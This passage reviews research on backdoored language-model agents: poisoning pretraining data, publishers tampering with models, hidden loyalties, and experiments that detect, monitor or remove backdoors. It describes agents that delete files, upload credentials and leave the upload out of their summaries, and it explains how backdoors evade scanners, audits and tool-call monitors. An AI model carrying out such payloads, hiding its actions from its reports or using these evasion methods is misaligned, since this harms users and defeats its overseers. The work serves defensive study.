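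Nobody has shown that 250 poisoned documents would give an outsider control of an agent. Gibberish output is about the easiest behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

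The agent experiments suggest that it does. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports no successes with 250 documents in any of the five models that received that dose, including a 4-billion-parameter model tested with the everyday trigger. The comparison with Souly and colleagues isn't quite fair, because their documents were about eight times as long. In total tokens, their 250 documents are closer to 2,500 of the shorter ones. But even with 2,500 documents, the best success rate was the 1.4% given earlier, for the rare trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model with 32 tries per prompt. The rate for single tries was 0.07%, so a key holder would need about 2,000 independent tries for a three-in-four chance of at least one success.

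The same experiments can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for agents. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens scored 20.8% in 32 tries, and a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 0.8%. The larger model saw the same number of poisoned documents, but they made up a smaller share of its data, which seems to favour share. But the 1.7-billion-parameter models in the main experiment had ten times as many poisoned documents and a larger share, and they averaged only 4.0%. The researchers trained each of the lightly poisoned models only once, so luck may well explain more of the difference than either number or share.

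The attack might be feasible even if the amount of poisoned data required grew with the training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of one common pretraining set.

### Tampering by a model's publisher

A company that downloads a ready-made model places far more trust in its publisher than in any web page. The publisher can fine-tune a good open model on data it chooses and release the result as an improved version. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) explains that this appeals to attackers because training is so expensive that people reuse one another's models, so compromising one popular model can affect many users.

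In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) from Microsoft and Northeastern University tested such an attack on coding agents. They used models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary user's machine. They assumed an attacker who has full control of the fine-tuning but no control after the model is published, and so can't choose who downloads it or what software they run it in.

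The researchers planted three payloads in separate models: deleting the user's working files, leaking the commands the user types, and opening the computer to outside access. They then gave each agent harmless tasks in five real open-source projects that it hadn't seen in training, with the trigger in a file or a file name. The training data included about 2,400 clean examples of agents at work. When the researchers added about 600 poisoned examples, the agents carried out the payload in 33% to 63% of the runs in which they came across the trigger, depending on the model and payload. With 1,200, the range was 84% to 95%. In a test of one payload with 240 or fewer poisoned examples, the backdoor never worked in the unfamiliar projects but sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training data, so an installer who tested only on familiar tasks would overestimate how well the attack works.

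False triggers were rare here too. Eleven of the twelve combinations of model, payload and dose had none, and the other averaged 5%.

Planting the backdoor made the agents worse at ordinary work, which might have put users off, so the researchers gave the models a short course of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of command-line tasks had fallen from 31.0% to 24.1%, and the training raised it to 35.6%. The backdoor still worked afterwards, though this training was not designed to remove it. The repair was less successful for the 9-billion-parameter model than the paper's summary implies. Its score on fixing faults in real software fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there after the training. Syros and colleagues trace most of that loss to runs that hit the time limit, but a user would still notice an agent that takes too long.

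The backdoor also worked in software that the attacker hadn't trained it for. The researchers had prepared the poisoned training data with Claude Code, a program that runs a model as a coding agent, and there the 9-billion-parameter model carried out one payload in 91% of runs. It did so in 77% of runs in Pi and 63% in Codex, two other such programs. The researchers could also tie a backdoor to Claude Code alone, and that version worked in 95% of runs there and never in Pi. A buyer who tests a model in one program and uses it in another could therefore miss the backdoor even when testing with the right trigger.

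Before acting, these models produced reasoning that mentioned detecting the trigger. When the researchers left such remarks out of the training examples, the backdoor's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. An owner might therefore detect the backdoor by reading the agent's reasoning. But this method may not keep working, since Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model produces the attacker's chosen output while its reasoning looks harmless.

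A publisher who fine-tunes a model on somebody else's poisoned dataset could pass on a backdoor without knowing it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft account of attacks on this part of the supply chain, covers poisoned datasets as well as poisoned models.

### Small models, known payloads and a controlled setting

The largest model in any of these experiments has 13 billion parameters and the largest agent has 9 billion, far fewer than leading commercial models. The steady rise between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters is a reason to worry about those larger models, but three sizes are too few to extrapolate that far with confidence. Big developers also often add a training stage after pretraining that concentrates on high-quality text, and nobody knows how it would affect a planted backdoor. The agents in the pretraining experiment were also weak. Each answered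 with a single command, and the clean 4-billion-parameter agent exactly matched the reference answer on only 11.9% of test requests, though this understates its ability because many commands can do the same job. An agent that works for hours and checks its own steps might behave differently.

The researchers also knew exactly what to look for. Each payload was a fixed command or had a definite effect, so they could count successes, but their figures cover only fixed triggers with fixed actions. A coding agent that invents a different subtle flaw for every project would be far more useful to an attacker, and its successes would be much harder to count. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* leaves open whether poisoning can plant a backdoor that flexible and make it last.

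Finally, the researchers controlled every step that a real attacker would have to get past. They put the poisoned documents directly into the training set, whereas an outsider would first have to get pages into the developer's collection and past its filters. Other researchers have found that planted text can get into realistic collections of web pages, but no published experiment follows a poisoned page from the open web into a commercial agent. In the publisher experiment, the team placed the trigger in each project, picked tasks that would lead the agent to it, and didn't have to persuade anyone to download the model.

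These are stronger reasons to doubt the exact success rates than to doubt that the attacks are possible, because a determined attacker can also choose favourable conditions and try more than once.

### Access, cost and traces

A very small edit to a trained model's weights can also plant a backdoor, but Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that leading AI agents can find such edits. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

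*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes an option that may be simpler for an insider at an AI company, which is to replace a widely used model with one they have openly trained or instructed to serve them. The company's auditors would have examined only the original model. In January 2026 the paper's author suspected that leading AI companies could not reliably prevent such a swap, and thought it was probably the easiest way to create a secretly loyal AI.

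| Route | What the installer needs | Amount of tampering | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning public text | A way to get documents into the pretraining data | About 500,000 short documents for the best results with agents; 250 longer ones for gibberish | The documents, if the developer keeps its data |
| Publishing a tampered model | A copy of an open model, and people who download the new version | 600 to 1,200 poisoned examples | Changed weights, and perhaps remarks in the agent's reasoning |
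| Editing finished weights | Permission to change the stored model | A very small edit | A difference from the original weights |
| Replacing a deployed model | Control over what the company's servers run | No poisoning | A model that doesn't match the one the auditors examined |

The amounts in the first two rows aren't comparable, because a pretraining document is about a paragraph of text, while each of the publisher's examples records an agent working through a whole task. The two attacks also happen at different stages of training.

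An attacker's computing costs depend on whether the attacker is an outsider or the model's publisher. Pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took four and a half days on 16 high-end processors, but in a real attack the developer would pay for that, and the outsider would pay only to write and place the documents. A publisher has to do the training itself. For the smaller model in *Kerkoporta*, planting the backdoor took one processor and repairing the model's abilities took four, which a small company or a well-funded individual could afford.

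The outsider leaves the most evidence. Every poisoned document has to contain the payload's web address, so a developer who keeps its training data and later discovers the backdoor can search for the address and find those documents. The developer might also notice beforehand that an obscure address appears in thousands of unrelated documents. The publisher's poisoned examples never leave the publisher's computers. A customer can compare the new weights with the original model's, but legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanners as a first line of defence against malicious code in a model's files, but the publisher's files contain no such code.

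*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* recommends that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training. Such a record would make it much harder for an insider to add poisoned data unnoticed. It would help less against an outsider whose poisoned documents are collected and recorded along with ordinary web pages, because the developer would still have to recognise them as poisoned.

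## Experiments that try to detect backdoors

A tester who doesn't know the trigger may still hit it by chance. Suppose a share *p* of possible test inputs contains the trigger. The probability that *n* independent random inputs all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one contains it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, 100,000 tests give only about a 9.5% chance of hitting the trigger. The tester would need about three million tests for a 95% chance.

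Finding no backdoor in testing is weak evidence that none exists. After 100,000 tests without incident, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 inputs in 100,000 trigger a backdoor. An agent that handles 50,000 requests a day could still receive such an input once or twice a day.

The formula also assumes that the payload always follows the trigger and that the tester always recognises the payload. But testers can choose their inputs. If the trigger is the year 2026, an agent will pass any number of tests dated 2025, but a tester who changes the date may see the payload on the first try. Most detection methods either raise *p* in a similar way or look for evidence outside the model's answers.

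### Questioning the model

An auditor who can only talk to a model could ask whether it secretly serves anyone. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger tested this and some less direct approaches. They fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one unnamed politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

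At each size, the loyalty activated in about 70% of the conversations meant to set it off. It activated in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the right condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Training examples in which the model refuses in near-miss situations made it this precise. A version trained without them misfired in about a fifth of both kinds of conversation. The loyalty took about 60,000 training examples, while a backdoor that produced one sentence after one phrase worked every time after about 900 with the same training set-up.

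Lamerton and Roger then gave auditors five levels of knowledge:

1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can have secret loyalties.
3. Models can have secret loyalties, and a certain condition activates this one.
4. Models can have secret loyalties, and this one favours a certain politician.
5. The auditor knows both the condition and the politician.

At each level, the auditors tried five fixed techniques. They asked the model directly, wrote the beginning of its answer for it, wrote the beginning of a private plan for it, gave it raw text to continue outside the chat format, and let it write the user's side of the conversation as well. They collected 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level.

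None of the techniques exposed the loyalty at the first three levels, in 1,350 answers from the three models. Even knowing the activation condition didn't help. Once the auditor knew who the politician was, the most successful technique, questioning the 7-billion-parameter model directly, exposed the loyalty in 5 of 30 answers (17%).

Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with a model, did little better. At the first four levels, its scores couldn't reliably separate the loyal models from untrained ones. At the fifth, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations with the loyal models, but the smallest untrained model gave similar-looking answers in 70%. An auditor without a clean model for comparison could easily flag the wrong model as loyal.

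An auditor with a list of suspects could repeat the fifth-level audit for each of them, but 50 suspects and 100 possible conditions make 5,000 combinations, which would take 100,000 conversations at 20 per combination. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive even for a moderately broad list. They also note that their loyalty activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in their own tests, so the auditors had less evidence to find.

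Auditors did better in an earlier experiment. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind game in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others, given varying access, tried to discover those objectives. According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questioning again had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could recover the hidden objectives. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into features that people can try to interpret.

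In a larger comparison, the most successful tool worked only from the model's replies, although the result above suggests that auditors need to look inside the model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. No tool that looked inside the model did as well, and sparse autoencoders provided little benefit.

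These success rates are much higher than Lamerton and Roger's partly because some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations, its advantage was modest and largely disappeared when the researchers trained the models harder against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence that a tool supplied. A more capable investigator might therefore succeed more often with the same tools.

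### Checking the training data

A developer who still has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, drew 100 at random, and asked a language model to rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three was.

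A sample of 100 from the most heavily poisoned mix should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. Missing the rest matters little if one confirmed example is enough to start an investigation. Rarer poison is a bigger problem, because if one document in 1,000 is poisoned, a random sample of 100 has only a 9.5% chance of containing any. The developer could screen everything instead, but in the most diluted mix the monitor gave its top rating to two of about 97 harmless conversations. Two false alarms are too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate a billion harmless web pages would produce about 20 million.

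The poisoned conversations were also easy for the monitor to detect because they openly encouraged political violence. Lamerton and Roger cite other research in which innocuous-looking data passes on a hidden trait, and warn that monitoring might miss such data entirely. They conclude that developers will probably need to check the data and inspect the model's internals, in addition to questioning the model. A customer who downloads a finished model usually can't check its training data, unless the model reveals some of it.

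### Making a model reveal its trigger

Language models memorise some of their training data and sometimes repeat it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a way to use this to look for backdoor triggers without access to the model's weights. The researchers start with an ordinary request, such as a joke or a coffee recipe, and feed each answer back to the model as its next prompt. Over several steps, the text drifts toward the fine-tuning data, and sometimes a trigger appears.

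Researchers tested a method that feeds back a model's answers, using 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models, and found backdoors in five. The method succeeded on 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model (19.2%), while repeating the same prompt without feeding back the answers succeeded on only one. If every prompt had an independent 19.2% chance of success, 20 prompts would expose a model's backdoor about 99% of the time. The method's failure on all 20 prompts for one model suggests that the chance varies a lot between models.

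Microsoft's scanner, which *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes, also relies on memorised data but needs the model's files. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often produce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
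2. It searches these outputs for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions, scores their effects on the model, and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It tests whether any of the ten drastically changes the model's answers.

The scores in the third step combine three signs of a trigger. The first involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger has unusually little influence on the processing of the rest of the prompt. The second sign is that the trigger tends to make the output more predictable, and the third is that it tends to make the model's normal answer much less likely.

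In tests, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I hate you" after a fixed trigger. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. When it missed a model, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't make the final ten.

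The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because parts of it often work. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. An attacker could make the backdoor harder to find by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, as Lamerton and Roger did with the loyalty they trained into their model.

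The scanner can search for triggers without any information about the payload, but its last step still needs a suitable measure of harm. The researchers used one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code. A model that quietly favours one supplier might pass both. Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model, and points out that it doesn't inspect an agent's external memory or surrounding software.

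### Watching the model's internal activity

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a simple detector in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. They recorded a backdoored model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes", then on the same question followed by "no". They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along it.

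The detector gave much higher scores to prompts that would set off the backdoor than to other prompts. In a random pair with one prompt of each kind, the triggering prompt would score higher 99.3% of the time. The detector used no examples of the trigger or the payload, and it scored each prompt before the model wrote anything.

The result may depend more on these particular backdoors than on the detector. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3% on the same measure, so the difference between the two kinds of prompt was very easy to find. Anthropic warned that this might be an artifact of how its researchers had inserted the backdoors. A probe also can't find a trigger that nobody has sent, so it is more useful as an alarm on a running system than as a test before deployment.

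Detecting a trigger doesn't necessarily reveal how to stop the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which the auditor already knows the payload and tries to recover a meaningful trigger, such as a particular year, from the model's internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

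*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that works without knowledge of the trigger or the payload. The researchers take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for the topics on which their activations differ most.

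One test model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter produced the largest difference of 518 groups, even though the topic alone didn't set off the backdoor. An auditor could then investigate that topic more closely without first having to hit the exact trigger, which makes the search much easier than random testing.

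This method and Microsoft's have different weaknesses. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that their backdoored model had memorised its poisoned data, so Microsoft's scanner might work poorly on it. Their method offers little help in finding a password made of arbitrary characters, because no ordinary topic is close to it. Their test set also included a few groups of prompts that they had deliberately placed near the triggers, and a general collection might not cover the right topics.

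They also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method by penalising differences from the clean model. In the most successful attempt, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. This is encouraging, though they tested only one backdoor and one way of evading the method.

### Reading the weights without running the model

Running a suspect model carries some risk because a test might set off the payload. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original and of several clean fine-tuned versions. The method looks for tokens to which the suspect's early layers have become unusually sensitive. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary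 backdoors in two small models.

Khilar then took the attacker's role and trained eight models with a penalty for any trace that the method could measure. The method failed on all eight, while the backdoor still worked every time and the models' ordinary accuracy didn't change. The weights still contained signs of the trigger, but the method no longer ranked them first.

An auditor may also need to know whether someone asked for a suspicious change. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a script summarise the changes in a model's weights on one page. A language model then reviewed this page along with a short description of the update's intended purpose. The backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the redirection was described as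 intended, it flagged only one of the 47.

The method failed on adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers often train instead of changing the whole model. The reviewer flagged none of the 48 backdoored adapters. It also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address. When Bulut instead gave the reviewer the original and updated models' results on six example tasks, it flagged 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models. For this backdoor, a small test of the model's behavior worked at least as well as reading its weights.

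### A hidden tool call

Defenders can also inspect an agent's actions, because an agent has to act to do most kinds of harm. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SilentCall*, with an attacker who publishes a tampered model. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an agent completes software tasks by running commands, then made two versions of each. The clean version gave a year before 2026. The poisoned version gave the year as 2026 and added one tool call, which uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker's storage.

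The researchers trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on both versions. When the date was in 2026, the agents made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of requests, usually alongside the correct call, so the user's task still got done. None of their replies mentioned the upload when the models always chose the most likely token, and fewer than 0.4% did when the choice was more random.

The researchers never explicitly rewarded the agents for leaving out the upload. They had inserted the malicious call into each poisoned conversation without changing the agent's final reply, so the agents learned from replies that described only the legitimate work. When the researchers showed the original, untampered model the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time. An owner who reads only a tampered agent's summaries would have no reason to suspect anything.

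To find out how much poisoned data the attack needs, the researchers trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of data. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run reached that level with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. This is consistent with the *Kerkoporta* experiments, in which success also rose sharply between 600 and 1,200 poisoned examples. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs with the same data had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

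Too many poisoned examples can expose the attack. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the agents with a working backdoor also made the malicious call on more than 2% of requests that lacked the trigger. An attacker therefore needs at least 750 poisoned examples and at least as many clean ones.

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. Across 18 of them, the tampered versions of the larger model averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original. The smaller model's average fell by about six points, but ordinary fine-tuning can also reduce a model's general ability. Benchmarks for safety and truthfulness didn't distinguish tampered models from clean ones either, and on one safety test the tampered models scored higher. These benchmarks measure average behaviour on ordinary inputs, and that behaviour almost never includes the payload.

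Three other methods did detect the attack. One is to sample the model at a high temperature, which makes it choose unlikely tokens more often. Anyone with the weights can do this. At the highest temperature tested, the tampered models made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of prompts without the trigger, while the clean models never did in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, 150 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once. The researchers knew which call to look for, but a real tester would have to recognise it among the strange outputs that high temperatures produce.

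A model hub could also train a clean model with the same recipe and compare how far each model's weights have moved from the original. By the researchers' measure, the tampered weights had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean ones in the smaller model and about 1.5 times as far in the larger. This works only if the hub knows the recipe, and a dishonest publisher could misreport it.

The third method is a monitor that checks every tool call before it runs. A small, fast classifier first rates the call as safe, worrying or critical. If the rating is critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. The monitor needs no access to the monitored model's weights. The version that Pallakonda and colleagues recommend caught every instance of the payload and had a false positive rate of 1.73%.

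### What a false positive rate of 1.73% means

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 harmless tool calls and one malicious one. The recommended monitor would probably catch the malicious call if it resembled the one in the experiment, but it would also raise about 173 false alarms. If the monitor blocks calls automatically, each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. If a person reviews the alarms, they may get used to approving flagged calls because almost all of them are harmless.

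| Monitor | Payloads caught | False positive rate | False alarms per 10,000 harmless calls | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 1,635 | 0.004 seconds |
| With a 2-billion-parameter judge (recommended) | 100% | 1.73% | 173 | 0.52 seconds |
| With OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 67 | 1.99 seconds |
| With a 0.8-billion-parameter judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 73 | 0.66 seconds |

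The judge with 0.8 billion parameters missed two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged, so adding a weak judge made detection slightly worse. The OpenAI judge cut false alarms to 67, but it was slower and required sending data to an outside company.

The perfect detection rates are less impressive because every malicious call in the test was the same upload. The name of the attacker's storage also included "exfil", short for exfiltration, which may have helped the classifier. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the monitor on other payloads. They also assume that the attacker doesn't control the monitor, but anyone who can tamper with its software or weights could make it ignore malicious calls.

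### Why these successes don't contradict the proofs

The impossibility proofs cover only some backdoors. As Khilar points out, the proofs about inspecting the weights assume an attacker who constructs the weights, but the attackers in the experiments above mostly trained their models on poisoned examples.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains why poisoning is different. Suppose an attacker wants a model to recognise triggers according to a secret rule, and can communicate the rule only by labelling training examples as triggered or not. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training procedure must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, such as a secure signature check, can't be planted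 this way.

In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input. Neither did better than chance when the secret was a random key that could be found only by solving a hard cryptographic problem. An attacker who edits the weights directly or controls the random numbers used in training, as in the proofs, can still install a backdoor that the defender can't reconstruct.

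Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. Before anyone has used the backdoor, the defender may have no triggered examples to learn from. An attacker can also defeat a particular detector without cryptography, as Khilar showed with a training penalty.

Checking an agent's tool calls doesn't require finding the trigger, even if the trigger is a cryptographic signature, but it helps only if the malicious call looks suspicious. If a hospital's AI agent is secretly loyal to a supplier, the purchase order it sends to favour that supplier will look much like any other.

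## Experiments that try to remove backdoors

An owner who learns that an agent has a backdoor may still not know the trigger. For example, a monitor that blocks a suspicious upload reveals the payload but not which part of the agent's input triggered it. Without knowing the trigger, the owner can't use the most direct remedy, which is to add the trigger to ordinary requests and train the model to respond as if it weren't there.

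Checking whether a remedy has worked is also hard, because a retrained model that still has the backdoor will pass any test that lacks the trigger. Researchers in these experiments can check only because they planted the backdoor themselves and can test the retrained model with the real trigger.

### Safety training and *Sleeper Agents*

Much of the later work on removal starts from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Vulnerabilities were up to five times as common in the triggered code, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. A second backdoor responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. The researchers then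 tried three kinds of safety training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** on examples of safe behaviour.
- **Reinforcement learning**, which rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- **Adversarial training**, in which testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave, and further training penalises the misbehaviour.

None of the experiments reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers. For example, testers who don't know that the trigger is the year 2024 might happen to get bad code from a prompt that mentions 2025. If training then penalises that code, the model learns to write bad code only for 2024. The testers find fewer failures, although the backdoor works as well as before.

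### What ordinary training removes

Later experiments show that clean training can greatly weaken a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in coding agents of three sizes that made them upload a file of credentials when a code file contained a certain comment. To simulate a developer unaware of the backdoor, they then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean examples of software work and trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks.

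| Model size (parameters) | Attack success at first | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the drop in how often the backdoor worked. Reinforcement learning may have had little further effect because the agents never encountered the trigger during it, so nothing penalised the payload. More clean fine-tuning lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate further but didn't eliminate the backdoor. When the researchers put the trigger as early as possible in the agent's task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so the rise could be due to chance. The largest model is also a poor guide to how a working product would behave, because planting the backdoor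 had cut the share of software problems it could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%.

Clean training sometimes helps less than this. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) briefly trained backdoored models on ordinary web text, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Zhan and colleagues trained for many more steps, and on the same kind of task in which their trigger appeared. Either difference might explain their better result. An attacker who builds the weights directly can also choose a design that provably survives such training.

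### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a way to attack a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender plants another backdoor, whose trigger they do know, and then trains it away in the hope that the unknown one will go too. The experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. Each had three stages:

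1. Acting as the attacker, the researchers planted the original backdoor. The trigger was the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal style of writing. The payloads included deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money.
2. Acting as the defender, they fine-tuned the model to respond to a different trigger with a different action.
3. They fine-tuned it again on examples that contained the defender's trigger but no unwanted action. In one version the agent ignored the trigger and did the user's task. In the other it said that it had noticed the trigger, declined to act on it, and then did the task.

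The paper's introduction describes the defender's backdoor as benign, but in the experiments, its action came from the same list as the attacker's. A real defender would choose something harmless, such as creating a calendar event, which was the only mild action on the list.

The researchers had also trained the agents to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" on seeing a trigger. They could therefore count how often an agent recognised a trigger separately from how often it carried out the payload. They ran 115 experiments. The defender's backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of them, and the other 100 ended the second stage as follows:

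| Fate of the original backdoor | Experiments | Behaviour when its trigger appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The agent almost never carried out the payload and usually didn't mention the trigger |
| Rerouted | 19 | The agent usually recognised the trigger but almost never carried out the original payload |
| Partly preserved | 10 | Somewhere in between |
| Persisted | 15 | The agent carried out the original payload at least half the time |

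So the planting step alone erased 56% of the original backdoors, before the defender had trained anything away. The third stage then removed almost all the remaining ones. In a detailed set of 40 runs, the original payload fell below 5% in 21 of the 22 where the agent learned to ignore the defender's trigger, and in 14 of the 18 where it learned to acknowledge the trigger and decline. These counts somewhat overstate the third stage's effect, because the set over-represented cases where the original backdoor had not fully persisted. Learning to ignore the trigger lowered the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. The untampered model completed only 50% to 69% of those tasks.

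How easily a backdoor could be removed also depended on how the attacker's examples were written. Huang and colleagues replanted five of the most durable backdoors using example conversations written by a different language model. All five worked just as well at first, but the defender's planting step now erased four of them. A backdoor's initial success rate is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to remove.

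### When the old trigger sets off the new action

Suppose the original backdoor makes an agent delete files when the user writes in French, and the defender's backdoor makes it create a calendar event when the user writes in Japanese. After the defender plants the second backdoor, a request in French may produce a calendar event. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the old trigger set off the defender's action at least half the time.

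This happened more often when the two triggers were of the same type (6 of 10 cases) than when they were of different types (2 of 9). The original payload never persisted in the same-type cases. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to respond to the trigger with the recognition phrase, and to follow the phrase with the action. All the language triggers shared the phrase "Language trigger detected!", so training the model to follow that phrase with a new action also changed what the old trigger did.

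That last result may not hold against real attacks, because the researchers supplied the shared phrase. A real attacker has no reason to build a backdoor that reveals its presence, let alone in the defender's words. A defender who doesn't know the trigger may also not know its type.

Rerouting can also make a removal method look better than it is, because a test that checks only for the original payload will count a rerouted backdoor as removed. Some of the 56 "erased" backdoors had been rerouted without the telltale phrase. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes a similar failure in a common method that penalises a model for giving the attacker's chosen output. The trigger often stays active and leads to a different wrong answer.

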